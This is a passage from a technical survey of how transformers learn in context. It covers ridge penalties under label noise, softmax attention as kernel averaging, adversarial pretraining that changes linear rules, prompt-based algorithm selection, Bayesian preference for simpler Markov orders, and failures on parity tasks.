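| $d^2$ | 53% | 57% |
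| $10d^2$ | 59% | 69% |
| $100d^2$ | 65% | 86% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 100% |

Magen and Vardi's count also scales as $d^2$ here, because the signal in these queries has a typical size of 1, and their $dk/R^2$ equals $d^2$ when $R = 1$ and $k = d$. So weak signals and noisy labels both raise the number of tasks this layer needs from about $d$ to about $d^2$ or more.

The simulations agree closely with the formulas. With $d = 32$ and $B = 10d^2$, the error was near 50% for short prompts and approached the 33% floor as pretraining and test prompts got longer together. For the unconstrained linear layer in 16 dimensions, the simulations differed slightly from the formulas only when prompts were short and tasks few. With $5d^2$ tasks, the softmax layer at $\beta = 4$ had a lower logistic loss than the linear theory predicts, but with $20d^2$ tasks its loss was higher than predicted.

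### What one linear layer cannot show

Pretraining can change only the $W$ of a single linear attention layer, not the form of its rule, however much better another kind of rule might do. Results from this layer therefore don't establish that harder pretraining leaves the procedure unchanged in general.

The restriction hurts performance when labels are flipped. Suppose a prompt has ten examples from two well-separated classes and three labels are wrong. When each input is multiplied by its label, seven lie near $\mu$ and three near $-\mu$. A rule that detects the two groups can correct the three wrong labels and use all ten examples. Averaging instead cancels the three against three of the others, and the result is only as informative as 1.6 clean examples. Noisy pretraining would reward a model for learning to correct labels, but this layer cannot do this.

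According to *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a single softmax layer can perform a gradient step that weights each example by its distance from the query and adapts the step size to the prompt. Training can adjust both the width of the neighbourhood around the query and the step size, while in a linear layer it can adjust only the step size. The softmax layer did better on the harder versions of a synthetic classification task, and both the shape of the neighbourhood and the adaptive step size contributed.

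In the multi-layer models of Lutz and colleagues, the update rule kept its form when 30% of the labels were wrong. This is weak evidence here, because the shuffling largely fixed that form in advance. The rule also kept its form when each input was assigned to the nearest of several random centres, which makes the class boundaries piecewise linear. Lutz and colleagues suggest that the rule tolerates noise through averaging, because wrong labels spread over several classes and largely cancel.

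### A harder objective that changes the rule

Adversarial pretraining changes the rule that even linear models learn. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies tasks in which an adversary may shift the query by any vector up to a fixed length but leaves the context examples unchanged. Adversarial pretraining minimises the loss under the worst possible shift.

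In suitable coordinates, the inputs times their labels have the same mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ in every task, but each task rotates these coordinates at random. Without an adversary, the best weight vector is $\Sigma^{-1}m$ in the task's own coordinates. With one, it is

$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} m,$$

where $\lambda$ is zero if the adversary can't move the query at all, and grows with the permitted shift. This has the same shape as ridge regression. Dividing by the variance favours features that are weak but very consistent, and an adversary can easily overturn those.

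For example, if $m = (2, 0.5)$, the variances are 1 and 0.05, and the adversary can shift the query by up to 1.11, then $\lambda = 1$.

| Rule | Weight vector | Error on clean queries | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an adversary | (2, 10) | 0.1% | 77.8% |
| Best under attack | (1, 0.48) | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Averaging | (2, 0.5) | 1.7% | 16.3% |

The best rule gets closer to averaging as the adversary gets stronger, just as ridge regression does when labels get noisier. Kumano proved that standard pretraining can't reach the lowest possible error under attack, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The exception is when the features that carry signal all have the same variance, because the best rules with and without an attack then point in the same direction.

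A single layer of the reduced form could learn neither of the first two rules in the table. Since every task has its own rotation, the best $W$ is a multiple of the identity, so the layer learns to average regardless of its training objective. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, earlier found that a single layer's robustness from adversarial pretraining carries over to new tasks. In their setting the coordinates are essentially the same for every task, so $W$ need not treat all directions alike. They bounded the expected score under attack, which doesn't determine the error.

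Adding layers removes this restriction. In Kumano's construction, each layer changes every label by a multiple of the score that the current average gives to the label's input. If the multiple is negative, the layer subtracts what the average already explains, as gradient descent does. One layer gives a multiple of $m$, two layers give a combination of $m$ and $\Sigma m$, and each further layer adds another power of $\Sigma$. In the example, the best rule without an adversary is $21m - 20\Sigma m$, and the best rule under attack is about $0.98m - 0.48\Sigma m$. Both rules combine $m$ and $\Sigma m$, with coefficients determined by the objective. In general, the proof requires as many layers as there are distinct variances among the features that carry signal.

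Kumano tested this in 100 dimensions with ten distinct variances, 40,000 pretraining tasks and 100,000 examples per prompt. With adversarial pretraining, the error under attack fell with depth. The two-layer model was already close to the theoretical minimum, and the ten-layer model essentially reached it. A ten-layer model with standard pretraining remained far from the minimum, so it had learned a different rule despite having the same architecture.

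Six-layer softmax transformers showed a similar trade-off on image classification, with test classes that didn't appear in pretraining. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 28% to 53% and lowered accuracy on clean queries from 77% to 67%. On Caltech-256, it raised accuracy under attack from 24% to 62% and lowered accuracy on clean queries by about three points. The objective therefore changes a softmax model's predictions, but these figures don't establish whether it changes the form of the procedure or only its coefficients.

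## Noise, smoothness and depth in softmax and multi-layer models

A single linear attention layer can only adjust its matrix $W$. Softmax and extra layers give a transformer more options, so harder pretraining tasks could lead it to learn a different kind of rule. Regression is a good test of this because theory gives the best possible predictor at every noise level.

### The best predictor under noise

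Suppose the entries of each task's weight vector $w$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Each label is $w^\top x_i$ plus normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of $w$ given the prompt is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 - \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\|w\|^2\Big).$$

The mean of this distribution gives the lowest expected squared error. Because the distribution is normal, its mean is also its peak, which is the $w$ that minimises

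$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\|w\|^2.$$

This is ridge regression with the penalty $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, the noise variance divided by the weight variance.

The two-example prompt from earlier, with (4, 0) labeled +1 and (1, −1) labeled −1, shows how the prediction shifts. The table treats the labels as numbers.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight vector | Prediction at (2, −1) |
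|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | (0.25, 1.25) | −0.75 |
| 1 | (0.20, 0.60) | −0.20 |
| 2.4 | (0.17, 0.34) | 0 |
| 10 | (0.115, 0.101) | 0.13 |
| 100 | (0.026, 0.010) | 0.04 |

The inputs in this prompt vary much more in one direction than in the perpendicular one, with sums of squares of about 17.1 and 0.94. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares estimate along each direction by $s/(s+\lambda)$, where $s$ is that direction's sum of squares. At $\lambda = 1$, it keeps 94% of the estimate in the first direction but only 48% in the second.

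The weak estimate is less reliable. If both variances are 1, the expected squared error in that direction is 1.07 for least squares, compared with 1 for guessing zero and 0.52 for ridge regression.

### Settings and procedures

The list of reference algorithms treats least squares and averaging as separate entries, but ridge regression moves from least squares towards averaging as $\lambda$ grows. A model that shifts from least squares to averaging as noise increases may therefore be using the same algorithm with a larger $\lambda$.

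We can say a model changes a setting if the same procedure still describes it with different constants, such as a penalty, a width or a number of steps. It changes its procedure if no choice of constants makes the old one fit.

With normal weights and normal noise, the best predictor is ridge regression, and more noise changes only the penalty. The form of the best predictor depends on how the tasks are distributed. For example, if each task has a single weight that is either +1 or −1, the best estimate of that weight is $\tanh(\sum_i x_i y_i/\sigma^2)$, which no ridge penalty reproduces. Here too, more noise changes only a constant, $\sigma^2$.

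Flipped labels in classification are different, because averaging cannot correct them whatever constant it uses. Theory gives the strongest reason to expect a new procedure in this case.

### Noise and depth in trained transformers

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues compared trained transformers with ridge regression and other methods. Their main tasks had eight-dimensional inputs and 40 examples per prompt. They trained for 500,000 steps and chose a 16-layer model after searching over model sizes.

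One measure was the squared difference between the model's predictions and those of each reference algorithm on the same prompts. The other was the difference between the algorithm's weights and those of a linear rule fitted to the model's predictions on many queries. With clean labels, the model differed from least squares by less than 0.01 on both measures for almost any number of examples, and it differed much more from nearest neighbour.

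They then varied the label noise and the variance of the weight vectors, using prompts with fewer examples than dimensions. In every case, the ridge penalty that best matched the model was the theoretically best one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. The model learned this penalty during training. If pretraining uses a single noise level, the weights can store the penalty. Pretraining on a mixture of noise levels is a different setting, because the model would have to infer the penalty from the prompt.

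Their experiments on depth used clean labels:

- One-layer models were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close.
- Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression.
- Models with eight or more layers matched least squares.

The ridge-like models can't have been responding to noise, since there was none and the best penalty was zero. A likelier explanation is that a few steps of gradient descent have much the same effect as a penalty. On the two-example prompt, with the step size of 0.1 used earlier, eight steps recover nearly all of the least-squares solution in the strong direction and 32% of it in the weak one. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 2.4$ keeps 88% and 28%. A model with too few layers can therefore resemble one trained on noisy data.

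Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks to read intermediate quantities from a transformer's activations. The vector $X^\top y$ became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. This suggests that the model computes its answer in stages, but it doesn't show which algorithm the model uses, because averaging, gradient descent and ridge regression all use $X^\top y$.

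They also proved that a transformer can represent steps of both gradient descent and ridge regression. Such proofs construct suitable weights by hand and do not show that training finds them. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara calls the experimental evidence that training produces gradient descent "still unclear". Matching predictions on familiar prompts can't settle the question, because a model can match on those and still fail on others, as Liu and colleagues' 12-layer transformer did with larger target values.

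*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that additional layers of linear attention help only when prompts are short if the inputs have the same covariance in every prompt, but help even with unlimited examples if the covariance changes from prompt to prompt. A fixed matrix can undo an imbalance between directions that is always the same, but a changing imbalance requires further gradient steps on the prompt itself, so the harder set of inputs calls for more steps of the same procedure.

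### The width of softmax attention

A single softmax layer also has a setting that linear attention lacks. Suppose its value for each example is the label, and its score for example $i$ is $m\, x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$. If all inputs have length 1, the inner product equals $1 - \frac12\|x_i - x_{\text{query}}\|^2$, and the prediction becomes

$$\hat y = \frac{\sum_i y_i\, e^{-m\|x_i - x_{\text{query}}\|^2/2}}{\sum_i e^{-m\|x_i - x_{\text{query}}\|^2/2}}.$$

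This is a kernel average, which weights each label by how close its input is to the query. The kernel is a Gaussian of width $1/\sqrt m$. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the same relation in terms of the softmax temperature, which is $1/m$ here.

For example, a query might sit at 0° on the unit circle, with one example labeled +1 at 10° and two labeled −1 at 40° and 90°.

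| $m$ | Width | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | −0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.98 |

A softmax layer can range from averaging all the labels equally to copying the label of the nearest neighbour. In linear attention, a larger $m$ multiplies every example's weight by the same factor, so it can't concentrate the weight on fewer examples.

The best width depends on both the noise and the function. Suppose $n$ inputs spread evenly over an interval of length 1, and the model averages the labels in a window of width $h$ around the query. If the function's slope is at most $L$, the true values in the window differ from the query's by up to about $Lh$. The window contains about $nh$ examples, so the squared error is roughly

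$$L^2h^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{nh}.$$

The best width is $h = (\sigma^2/2nL^2)^{1/3}$. With $n = 100$ examples, a slope of $L = 1$ and a noise variance of $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, the best width is 0.1, so the window holds about ten examples. Multiplying the noise variance by eight doubles the best width, and multiplying the slope by eight cuts it to a quarter.

Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, proved that the softmax layer with the lowest pretraining loss follows this pattern. Their measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant $L$, the steepest slope a function can have. For inputs on a sphere and functions made of two linear pieces joined at a kink, the best $m$ lies between constant multiples of

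$$\Big(\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{1/(d+2)} \quad\text{and}\quad \Big(\frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{2/(d+2)}.$$

In five dimensions, a hundredfold increase in noise variance lowers these bounds by factors of about 1.9 and 3.7. The bounds are too far apart to determine the exact width, but they establish the trend.

The theorem describes the best weights but does not establish whether training reaches them. In training runs with five-dimensional inputs, the learned matrix grew larger for steeper functions, and grew more slowly with noisier labels and faster with longer prompts. These results agree with the theorem, including for cosine functions, which its explicit bounds do not cover.

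A test with new functions showed that the layer had learned how steep its training functions were and little else about them. A layer trained on linear functions did well on cosine functions with the same maximum slope. Layers trained on cosine functions ten times flatter or ten times steeper did badly on those same test functions. A window that is too wide blurs a steep function, while one that is too narrow fails to average out the noise.

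The window's width can also vary by direction. Collins and colleagues found that when the labels depend on only a few directions of the input, a softmax layer learns to ignore distances in the other directions. They proved this for linear functions when the labels have no noise or the prompt has two examples, and also observed it in training for quadratic and cosine functions.

Shen, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Adaptive Kernel Learners across Tasks for In-Context Learning*, compared linear and nonlinear tasks. Each prompt contained 16 examples with five-dimensional inputs, in which only two directions mattered. They measured the correlation between the attention scores in a trained transformer's last layer and the example weights of four known methods.

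| Method | Linear tasks | Nonlinear tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, relevant directions only | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Gaussian kernel, relevant directions only | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Least squares, all directions | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Gaussian kernel, all directions | 0.44 | 0.39 |

On nonlinear tasks, the scores clearly resembled a local average over the two relevant directions. On linear tasks, the correlations of 0.66 and 0.64 are far too close to distinguish least squares from a local average, since they varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about 0.25. These correlations only hint at a change of procedure from one method to the other. They are much better evidence that training found the relevant directions. The accompanying theory constructs transformers that carry out both methods, so it shows only what a model can represent.

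### Kernel gradient descent in classification

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, describe a similar calculation for classification as a step of gradient descent. Start with a classifier that gives every class a score of zero, and take one step on the logistic loss, using a kernel $k$ to compare inputs. Up to a constant that is the same for every class, the query's score for class $c$ becomes

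$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} k(x_i, x_{\text{query}}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If $k$ is the ordinary inner product, this is averaging. If $k$ is a Gaussian curve, nearby examples count more, and the step is called kernel gradient descent.

Softmax attention also divides by the sum of $k$ over all examples, which makes the effective step smaller where many examples surround the query. Each class's score is then a constant $c_\eta$ times its share of the attention, which is the kernel average from the previous section applied to class labels. "Nearest neighbours with a soft window" and "one step of kernel gradient descent" can therefore describe the same layer.

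In the experiments, inputs lay on a sphere, and each of 100 context examples took its class from the nearest of five random class vectors. With three-dimensional inputs, the constants extracted from a trained layer imply a width of about 0.30, so an example 60° from the query has 0.4% of the weight of one at the query. The extracted $c_\eta$ was about 7, so the layer gives a class a probability of 99.7% if all the attention falls on it. If two classes share the attention equally, each gets about 48%.

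The proof shows only that softmax attention can represent this procedure. The evidence that training produces it comes from experiments in which the trained layer closely matched the formula on loss, confidence and the probability of the correct class. The learned width was small in two dimensions and larger in higher dimensions, where fewer examples lie close to the query. In ten dimensions, the constants were still changing when training stopped, and the match was slightly worse.

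Training did not always produce this solution. In a minority of runs, the layer attended to the examples furthest from the query and subtracted their labels, a strategy Dragutinović and colleagues call elimination. This happened more often when there were few classes. If the nearest and furthest examples have the same label, elimination counts against that label while the usual strategy favours it. Yet the same formula describes both strategies, with the signs of two constants reversed, so changing a formula's constants can matter as much as changing the procedure.

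### Normalised gradient descent and the max-margin classifier

With several softmax layers, a transformer can go from averaging to the max-margin classifier by repeating one step. Zhang and Cao, in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_i s_i\, y_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i}}{\sum_j e^{-y_j\theta^\top x_j}}.$$

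Here $\theta$ is the current weight vector and $\alpha$ is the step size. The update is gradient descent on the exponential loss, with the gradient divided by the loss. The weights $s_i$ have exactly the form of softmax attention and are largest for the examples that $\theta$ classifies worst.

At $\theta = 0$, all the attention weights are equal, so the first layer computes the averaging classifier. On the two-example prompt with $\alpha = 1$, this gives $\theta = (1.5, 0.5)$, which mislabels the context example (1, −1). The second layer puts 99.9% of its attention on that example and produces $\theta$ of about (0.50, 1.50), which labels both examples correctly. The prediction at (2, −1) also changes from +1 to −1, matching the max-margin classifier. For separable data and small enough steps, the distance to the max-margin direction after $L$ layers is at most proportional to $\log n/(\alpha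 L)$, which shrinks much faster than the $1/\log t$ rate of ordinary gradient descent.

In this model, the number of layers determines whether the output resembles averaging or max-margin, so the two need not be different procedures either.

Zhang and Cao prove that an $L$-layer transformer can represent $L$ of these steps exactly. They also prove that training finds the step in a single layer, if the layer learns to copy an ordinary gradient step and the prompts are long enough. The layer learns the normalised version because softmax weights add to one. In this setting the loss is nearly the same for every training prompt, so dividing by it changes little except the step size.

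For deeper models, the proof covers applying that one trained layer repeatedly. The evidence that a multi-layer model learns the procedure when trained as a whole is experimental. Among models with 5, 10 and 20 layers trained to output the true weight vector, those with more layers had lower errors, and the 20-layer model's weight matrices had the predicted structure. However, all layers shared the same weights, so the architecture already required the model to repeat one step.

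The labels in these tasks were always correct, and the procedure would handle wrong ones badly. Suppose nine of ten examples score 2 in favour of their labels, and the tenth has a flipped label and scores −2. The flipped example would get 86% of the next layer's attention. Multiplying the scores inside the softmax by a small constant spreads the attention more evenly and brings each step closer to averaging. Noisy pretraining might favour such a constant, which would again be a change of setting. Zhang and Cao did not test this.

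### When extra layers change the procedure

Extra layers can also help by repeating the same lookup. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two tasks. In the easy task, the model copies the label of the context example that matches the query. In the harder one, it averages the labels of the two most similar examples. One softmax layer solved the easy task by putting almost all its attention on the matching example. On the harder task, adding layers lowered the error towards a plateau, and the error above that plateau was inversely proportional to the number of layers.

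Independent errors shrink in this way when several predictions are averaged, and each layer makes its own prediction from the same context. The plateau comes from an error that all layers share, because softmax has difficulty giving exactly half the attention to each of two examples and none to the rest. The harder task thus led to more copies of one operation. The design largely ensured this, since the context representations stayed fixed and no layer could build on another's result.

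Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, study models whose layers can build on one another. The tasks are linear regressions, and each layer can extract only a limited number of measurements of the weight vector from the context. When the weights are normally distributed, the uncertainty left after a measurement depends on the direction measured but not on the result. Choosing each measurement based on earlier results therefore has no advantage, and a single layer that makes all the measurements at once does just as well.

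They then arranged the weights in a binary tree. Each branching point has its own coordinate, and a task's weight vector uses only the coordinates along one path from the root to a leaf. A tree with ten levels has 1,023 coordinates, but a model can follow the path with ten measurements if it uses each result to choose the next measurement. A one-layer model has to choose all its measurements in advance, and its error is larger for the same number of measurements.

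Trained multi-layer models reached the errors that the theory predicts for this adaptive strategy. When Raj and Reddy replaced the models' intermediate representations, the information that later layers collected changed accordingly. The models had therefore learned a procedure in which later steps depend on earlier results, which a fixed set of measurements cannot reproduce with any choice of constants.

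This is the clearest change of procedure in these experiments, and it was caused by the structure of the task distribution rather than noise. The evidence on noise, slope and input dimension supports changes to a procedure's settings, such as a larger penalty, a different width or more steps. It doesn't rule out a new procedure for flipped labels, where theory gives the most reason to expect one. Apart from the symmetry probe, whose shuffling largely fixed the form of the rule, none of these experiments pretrained a softmax classifier on wrong labels.

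## Several procedures in one model, chosen from the prompt

A trained model can behave like one algorithm on some prompts and like another on the rest. The weights stay fixed, and the prompt determines which algorithm describes the output. This differs from selection during training, in which one solution replaces another in the weights.

For example, suppose half of the pretraining tasks have label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other half 0.5. With 20-dimensional inputs and weights of variance 1/20, the best ridge penalty is 0.2 for the first half and 5 for the second. No single penalty suits both, so a good model has to infer the right one from the prompt.

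### Two ways to build a selector

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, proved that transformers can do this. They gave two constructions.

In the first method, the model splits the context examples into two groups. It runs several algorithms on the first group, such as ridge regression with $K$ different penalties, and measures each one's error on the second. It then outputs a weighted average of the predictors with the lowest or nearly lowest error. Statisticians often choose a penalty this way. For tasks with $K$ noise levels and $N$ examples per prompt, the expected error exceeds the best possible by at most a multiple of $(\log K/N)^{1/3}$, so halving that bound takes eight times as many examples.

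In the second construction, the model tests the data before it runs a learning algorithm. For example, to choose between regression and classification, it can check what share of the labels are exactly 0 or 1. The labels 0, 1, 1 give a share of 1, so the model uses logistic regression. The labels 0.3, 1, −0.7 give a share of ⅓, so it uses least squares. A single attention layer with six heads can compute this share.

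Holding out examples works for almost any set of algorithms, but leaves fewer examples for fitting. A test leaves all the examples for fitting, but works only if some simple statistic can separate the tasks. For both constructions, Bai and colleagues set the weights by hand and replaced softmax with a simpler function, so the proofs don't show that training finds either one.

They also trained 12-layer transformers on mixed tasks. One model, trained on noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5, nearly matched ridge regression with the right penalty for each level, at every prompt length. Ridge regression with any fixed penalty and models trained on a single noise level did worse on at least one of the two levels. Another model, trained on linear regression and linear classification, matched least squares on the regression tasks and logistic regression on the classification tasks.

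These results make it unlikely that the trained model holds out a large share of its examples. At the lower noise level, ridge regression on 20 examples in 20 dimensions misses about a tenth of the weight vector's squared length. Fitting only ten examples misses at least half, because they carry no information about ten of the 20 directions. A model could choose a penalty with held-out examples and then refit on all 20, but the construction does not include the refit.

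### When both a simple and a complex rule fit

Selection is harder to explain when one class of tasks contains the other. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues studied this case with Markov chains in *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025). In a Markov chain of order $s$, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the last $s$ symbols. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols don't matter, so a model could use an order-3 rule for both.

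A transformer was trained on sequences of 300 symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, half generated by random order-1 Markov chains and half by random order-3 chains. On new order-1 sequences, its predictions matched how often each symbol had followed the current one earlier in the prompt. On new order-3 sequences, they matched how often each symbol had followed earlier occurrences of the last three symbols.

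The regression version used inputs with $d = 10$ or $20$ dimensions. Half of the tasks used all $d$ weights, and the other half, the simple tasks, used only the first $d/2$. When a prompt from a simple task has at least $d/2$ but fewer than $d$ examples, least squares can fit the labels exactly with either the first $d/2$ weights or all $d$. The two fits usually give different predictions for a new input, and the model's predictions were much closer to those of the fit with $d/2$ weights.

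### Where the penalty on complexity comes from

Bayes' rule explains the preference. If the classes are equally common in pretraining, the probability of class $s$ given a prompt $X$ is

$$p(s \mid X) = \frac{p(X \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} p(X \mid s')}.$$

Here $p(X \mid s)$ is the probability of the prompt averaged over all tasks in the class, not its probability under the best-fitting task. A complex class can produce more kinds of data, so it gives less probability to each of them.

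The penalty is easy to calculate when the only symbols are A and B. An order-0 chain has one unknown probability of A, while an order-1 chain has two, one for symbols after an A and one for symbols after a B. If all values of an unknown probability are equally likely in advance, the probability of a particular sequence of $n$ symbols with $h$ As, averaged over those values, is $h!\,(n-h)!/(n+1)!$. For order 1, we apply this formula separately to the symbols after an A and the symbols after a B, then multiply the results. The table compares the two orders for 20 symbols, ten after an A and ten after a B.

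| As among the ten after A | As among the ten after B | Order 0 | Order 1 | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | Order 0, by a factor of 2 |
| 8 | 2 | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | Order 1, by a factor of 16 |

In the first row, the best-fitting chain of either order gives every symbol a probability of ½, so the factor of 2 comes entirely from the averaging. With 200 symbols in the same proportions, the factor would be 5.7.

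For long prompts of $T$ symbols from an alphabet of $V$, Deora and colleagues use the standard approximation

$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \log L_s - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T,$$

where $L_s$ is the highest probability that any order-$s$ chain gives the prompt and $V^s(V-1)$ is the number of free parameters. With three symbols, that number is 6 for order 1 and 54 for order 3. If the true chain has order 1, the extra parameters hardly improve the fit, and the penalty favours the simpler class. If it has order 3, the improvement in $\log L_s$ grows in proportion to $T$ and eventually outweighs the penalty, which grows only with $\log T$. At $T = 300$, each group of three symbols occurs only about 11 times, so the formula considerably overstates the penalty.

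In the regression version, Deora and colleagues find that the ratio of probability densities grows faster than exponentially with $d$. A simpler argument applies when there is no label noise and there are more than $d/2$ examples. A random task that uses all $d$ weights then has zero probability of producing labels that half of the weights can fit exactly, so when such a fit exists, the posterior probability of the simple class is 1.

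The preference for simple rules depends on the pretraining tasks. A transformer trained only on order-3 chains kept using order-3 statistics on order-1 prompts, and a model trained only on full-dimensional regression kept using the full-dimensional solution. In mixed training, the model learned the order-1 rule even when only 10% of the sequences had order 1. The order-3 rule became harder to learn as the share of order-3 sequences fell, and the smallest model never learned it. The difficulty of a task class can thus determine whether the model learns the procedure it would need to select.

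Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on strings of five to seven bits. The simple rule labeled each string by its first bit, and the complex rule by the majority of three chosen bits. When the two rules agreed on every example in the prompt but disagreed on the query, GPT-4's answers followed the simple rule. When the rules disagreed on every example and the labels followed the majority rule, its answers agreed more often with the majority rule.

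The second result is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned the majority rule. If the rules disagree on every example, every label is the opposite of the first bit, so "flip the first bit" explains the prompt equally well and gives the same answer on the query. The first result suggests a preference for a simple rule, but copying the first bit isn't a special case of the majority rule, so the test didn't use nested classes.

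### The best rate at every smoothness level

The same penalty helps a model adapt to functions of different smoothness. As the number of context examples grows, the best achievable error falls faster for smooth functions than for rough ones, so a model that treated every function as rough would learn the smooth ones too slowly.

Ma and colleagues proved that one transformer can reach the best rate at every smoothness level in its pretraining mixture, without a label for the task's smoothness. The predictor with the lowest expected pretraining loss is the posterior mean, which averages the predictions of all functions in the pretraining distribution, weighted by their probability given the prompt. A large enough transformer, trained on enough tasks, comes arbitrarily close to this average.

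The other step is to show that the posterior mean adapts. Smooth candidates fit a rough function badly and lose posterior weight, while the penalty on complexity keeps rough candidates from dominating when the function is smooth. The same result holds when tasks also differ in how many directions of the input matter. Even a method designed for the test distribution could not achieve a faster rate. A bound on the average error over the mixture would be less informative, because the roughest tasks usually dominate that average.

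The theorem assumes that training finds the lowest pretraining loss, and it gives no required model size or number of tasks. In simulations with a 24-layer transformer, 30 examples per prompt and functions that depend on a single direction, the error fell as the smoothness rose from 2 to 4. As the theory suggests, the logarithm of the error was roughly linear in $2\beta/(2\beta+1)$, the exponent in the best rate for smoothness $\beta$ and one relevant direction. But the exponent rises only from 0.80 to 0.89 over the four levels tested, so the simulations are a weak check of the exact rate.

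### Boolean functions and the failure on parity

In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model on each of several classes of functions that map several bits to one. A conjunction outputs 1 only if certain bits have required values, such as "bit 2 is 1 and bit 6 is 0". A three-term DNF outputs 1 if at least one of three conjunctions does. A halfspace gives each bit a whole-number weight and checks whether the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. The table gives accuracy on the last input of the prompt.

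| Task | Bits | Inputs in the prompt | Averaging | Nearest neighbour | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 28 | 70 | 68% | 81% | 100% |
| Three-term DNF | 28 | 100 | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Majority of some bits | 28 | 100 | 81% | 68% | 92% |
| Halfspace | 20 | 70 | 82% | 70% | 86% |
| Parity of 2 bits | 10 | 140 | 49% | 82% | 54% |
| Parity of any number of bits | 20 | 140 | 51% | 49% | 51% |

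On conjunctions, the transformer needed about as many examples as known learning algorithms do. It also learned them well when 10% of the pretraining labels were wrong. The researchers tested the model trained with noisy labels for accuracy on clean prompts, which doesn't show whether the noise had changed its procedure.

The prompt contained enough information to solve parity, so the failure had another cause. There are only 45 ways to choose two bits from ten, and each random example rules out about half of the wrong pairs. A small network trained by gradient descent on the examples from a single prompt reached 100% accuracy.

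A fairly simple procedure would also work for this task. If bits and labels are written as ±1, the label is the product of the two hidden bits. A model could compute the products of all 45 pairs of bits in each input, multiply each product by the label, and average the results for each pair over the examples. It could then use these averages to weight the query's products. The correct pair has an average of exactly 1, and the others have averages near 0. By a normal approximation, this would label about 96% of queries correctly. A transformer's feedforward layers can approximate the products and its attention can do the averaging, so the difficulty is probably in training. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that the gradients fell close to zero after a few training steps, but they could not explain exactly why.

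One candidate measure for predicting which classes are hard was the average correlation between two random functions from the class. It was 95% for conjunctions, 51% for three-term DNFs, 21% for majorities and nearly zero for parities, in line with the transformer's accuracies. However, it was also nearly zero for halfspaces, which the transformer partly learned. The measure adds positive and negative correlations before taking the absolute value, so correlations between halfspaces can cancel. Parities score near zero for a different reason, which is that any two different parities are uncorrelated.

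Park, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, later trained models on the smaller parity task for 500,000 steps, using prompts with ten bits, two of them relevant. The transformer still did no better than guessing. Mamba, a network that reads the prompt in order and keeps a running summary of it, learned the task, as did a hybrid that combines attention with Mamba layers. Ten bits form only 45 possible pairs, so a model can succeed by checking them all. The result therefore doesn't show that either network learned Gaussian elimination or could handle much larger parities.

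Letting a transformer write out intermediate steps also makes parity easier. According to *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024), these steps exponentially reduce the number of training samples needed, and *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a better learning bound when they are used. Both papers study a parity that the model learns in its weights, so they don't settle whether a plain transformer can learn to find a new parity from each prompt.

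### Two algorithms for conjunctions

Bhattamishra and colleagues also found what looks like selection within a single class of tasks. They used teaching sequences, which are short lists of examples that only one function in the class fits. For the conjunction "bit 1 is 1 and bit 3 is 0" on four bits, four examples are enough:

- 1000 and 1101 both have the label 1. Bits 2 and 4 differ between them, so neither can matter.
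- 0000 has the label 0, and only bit 1 can be responsible.
- 1010 has the label 0, and only bit 3 can be responsible.

A transformer trained on ordinary random prompts still learned the function, but it could not take advantage of teaching sequences and so needed more examples. A transformer trained only on prompts that began with teaching sequences predicted perfectly after them, but did badly on ordinary prompts. A third model, trained on an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompt, was nearly optimal on both. The researchers conclude that it had learned two algorithms and used the more efficient one whenever the prompt allowed it.

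Transformers also perfectly predicted parities with few relevant bits after seeing a teaching sequence. The known hardness results don't apply in this case because the inputs are no longer uniformly random.

### Selection or a single Bayesian predictor?

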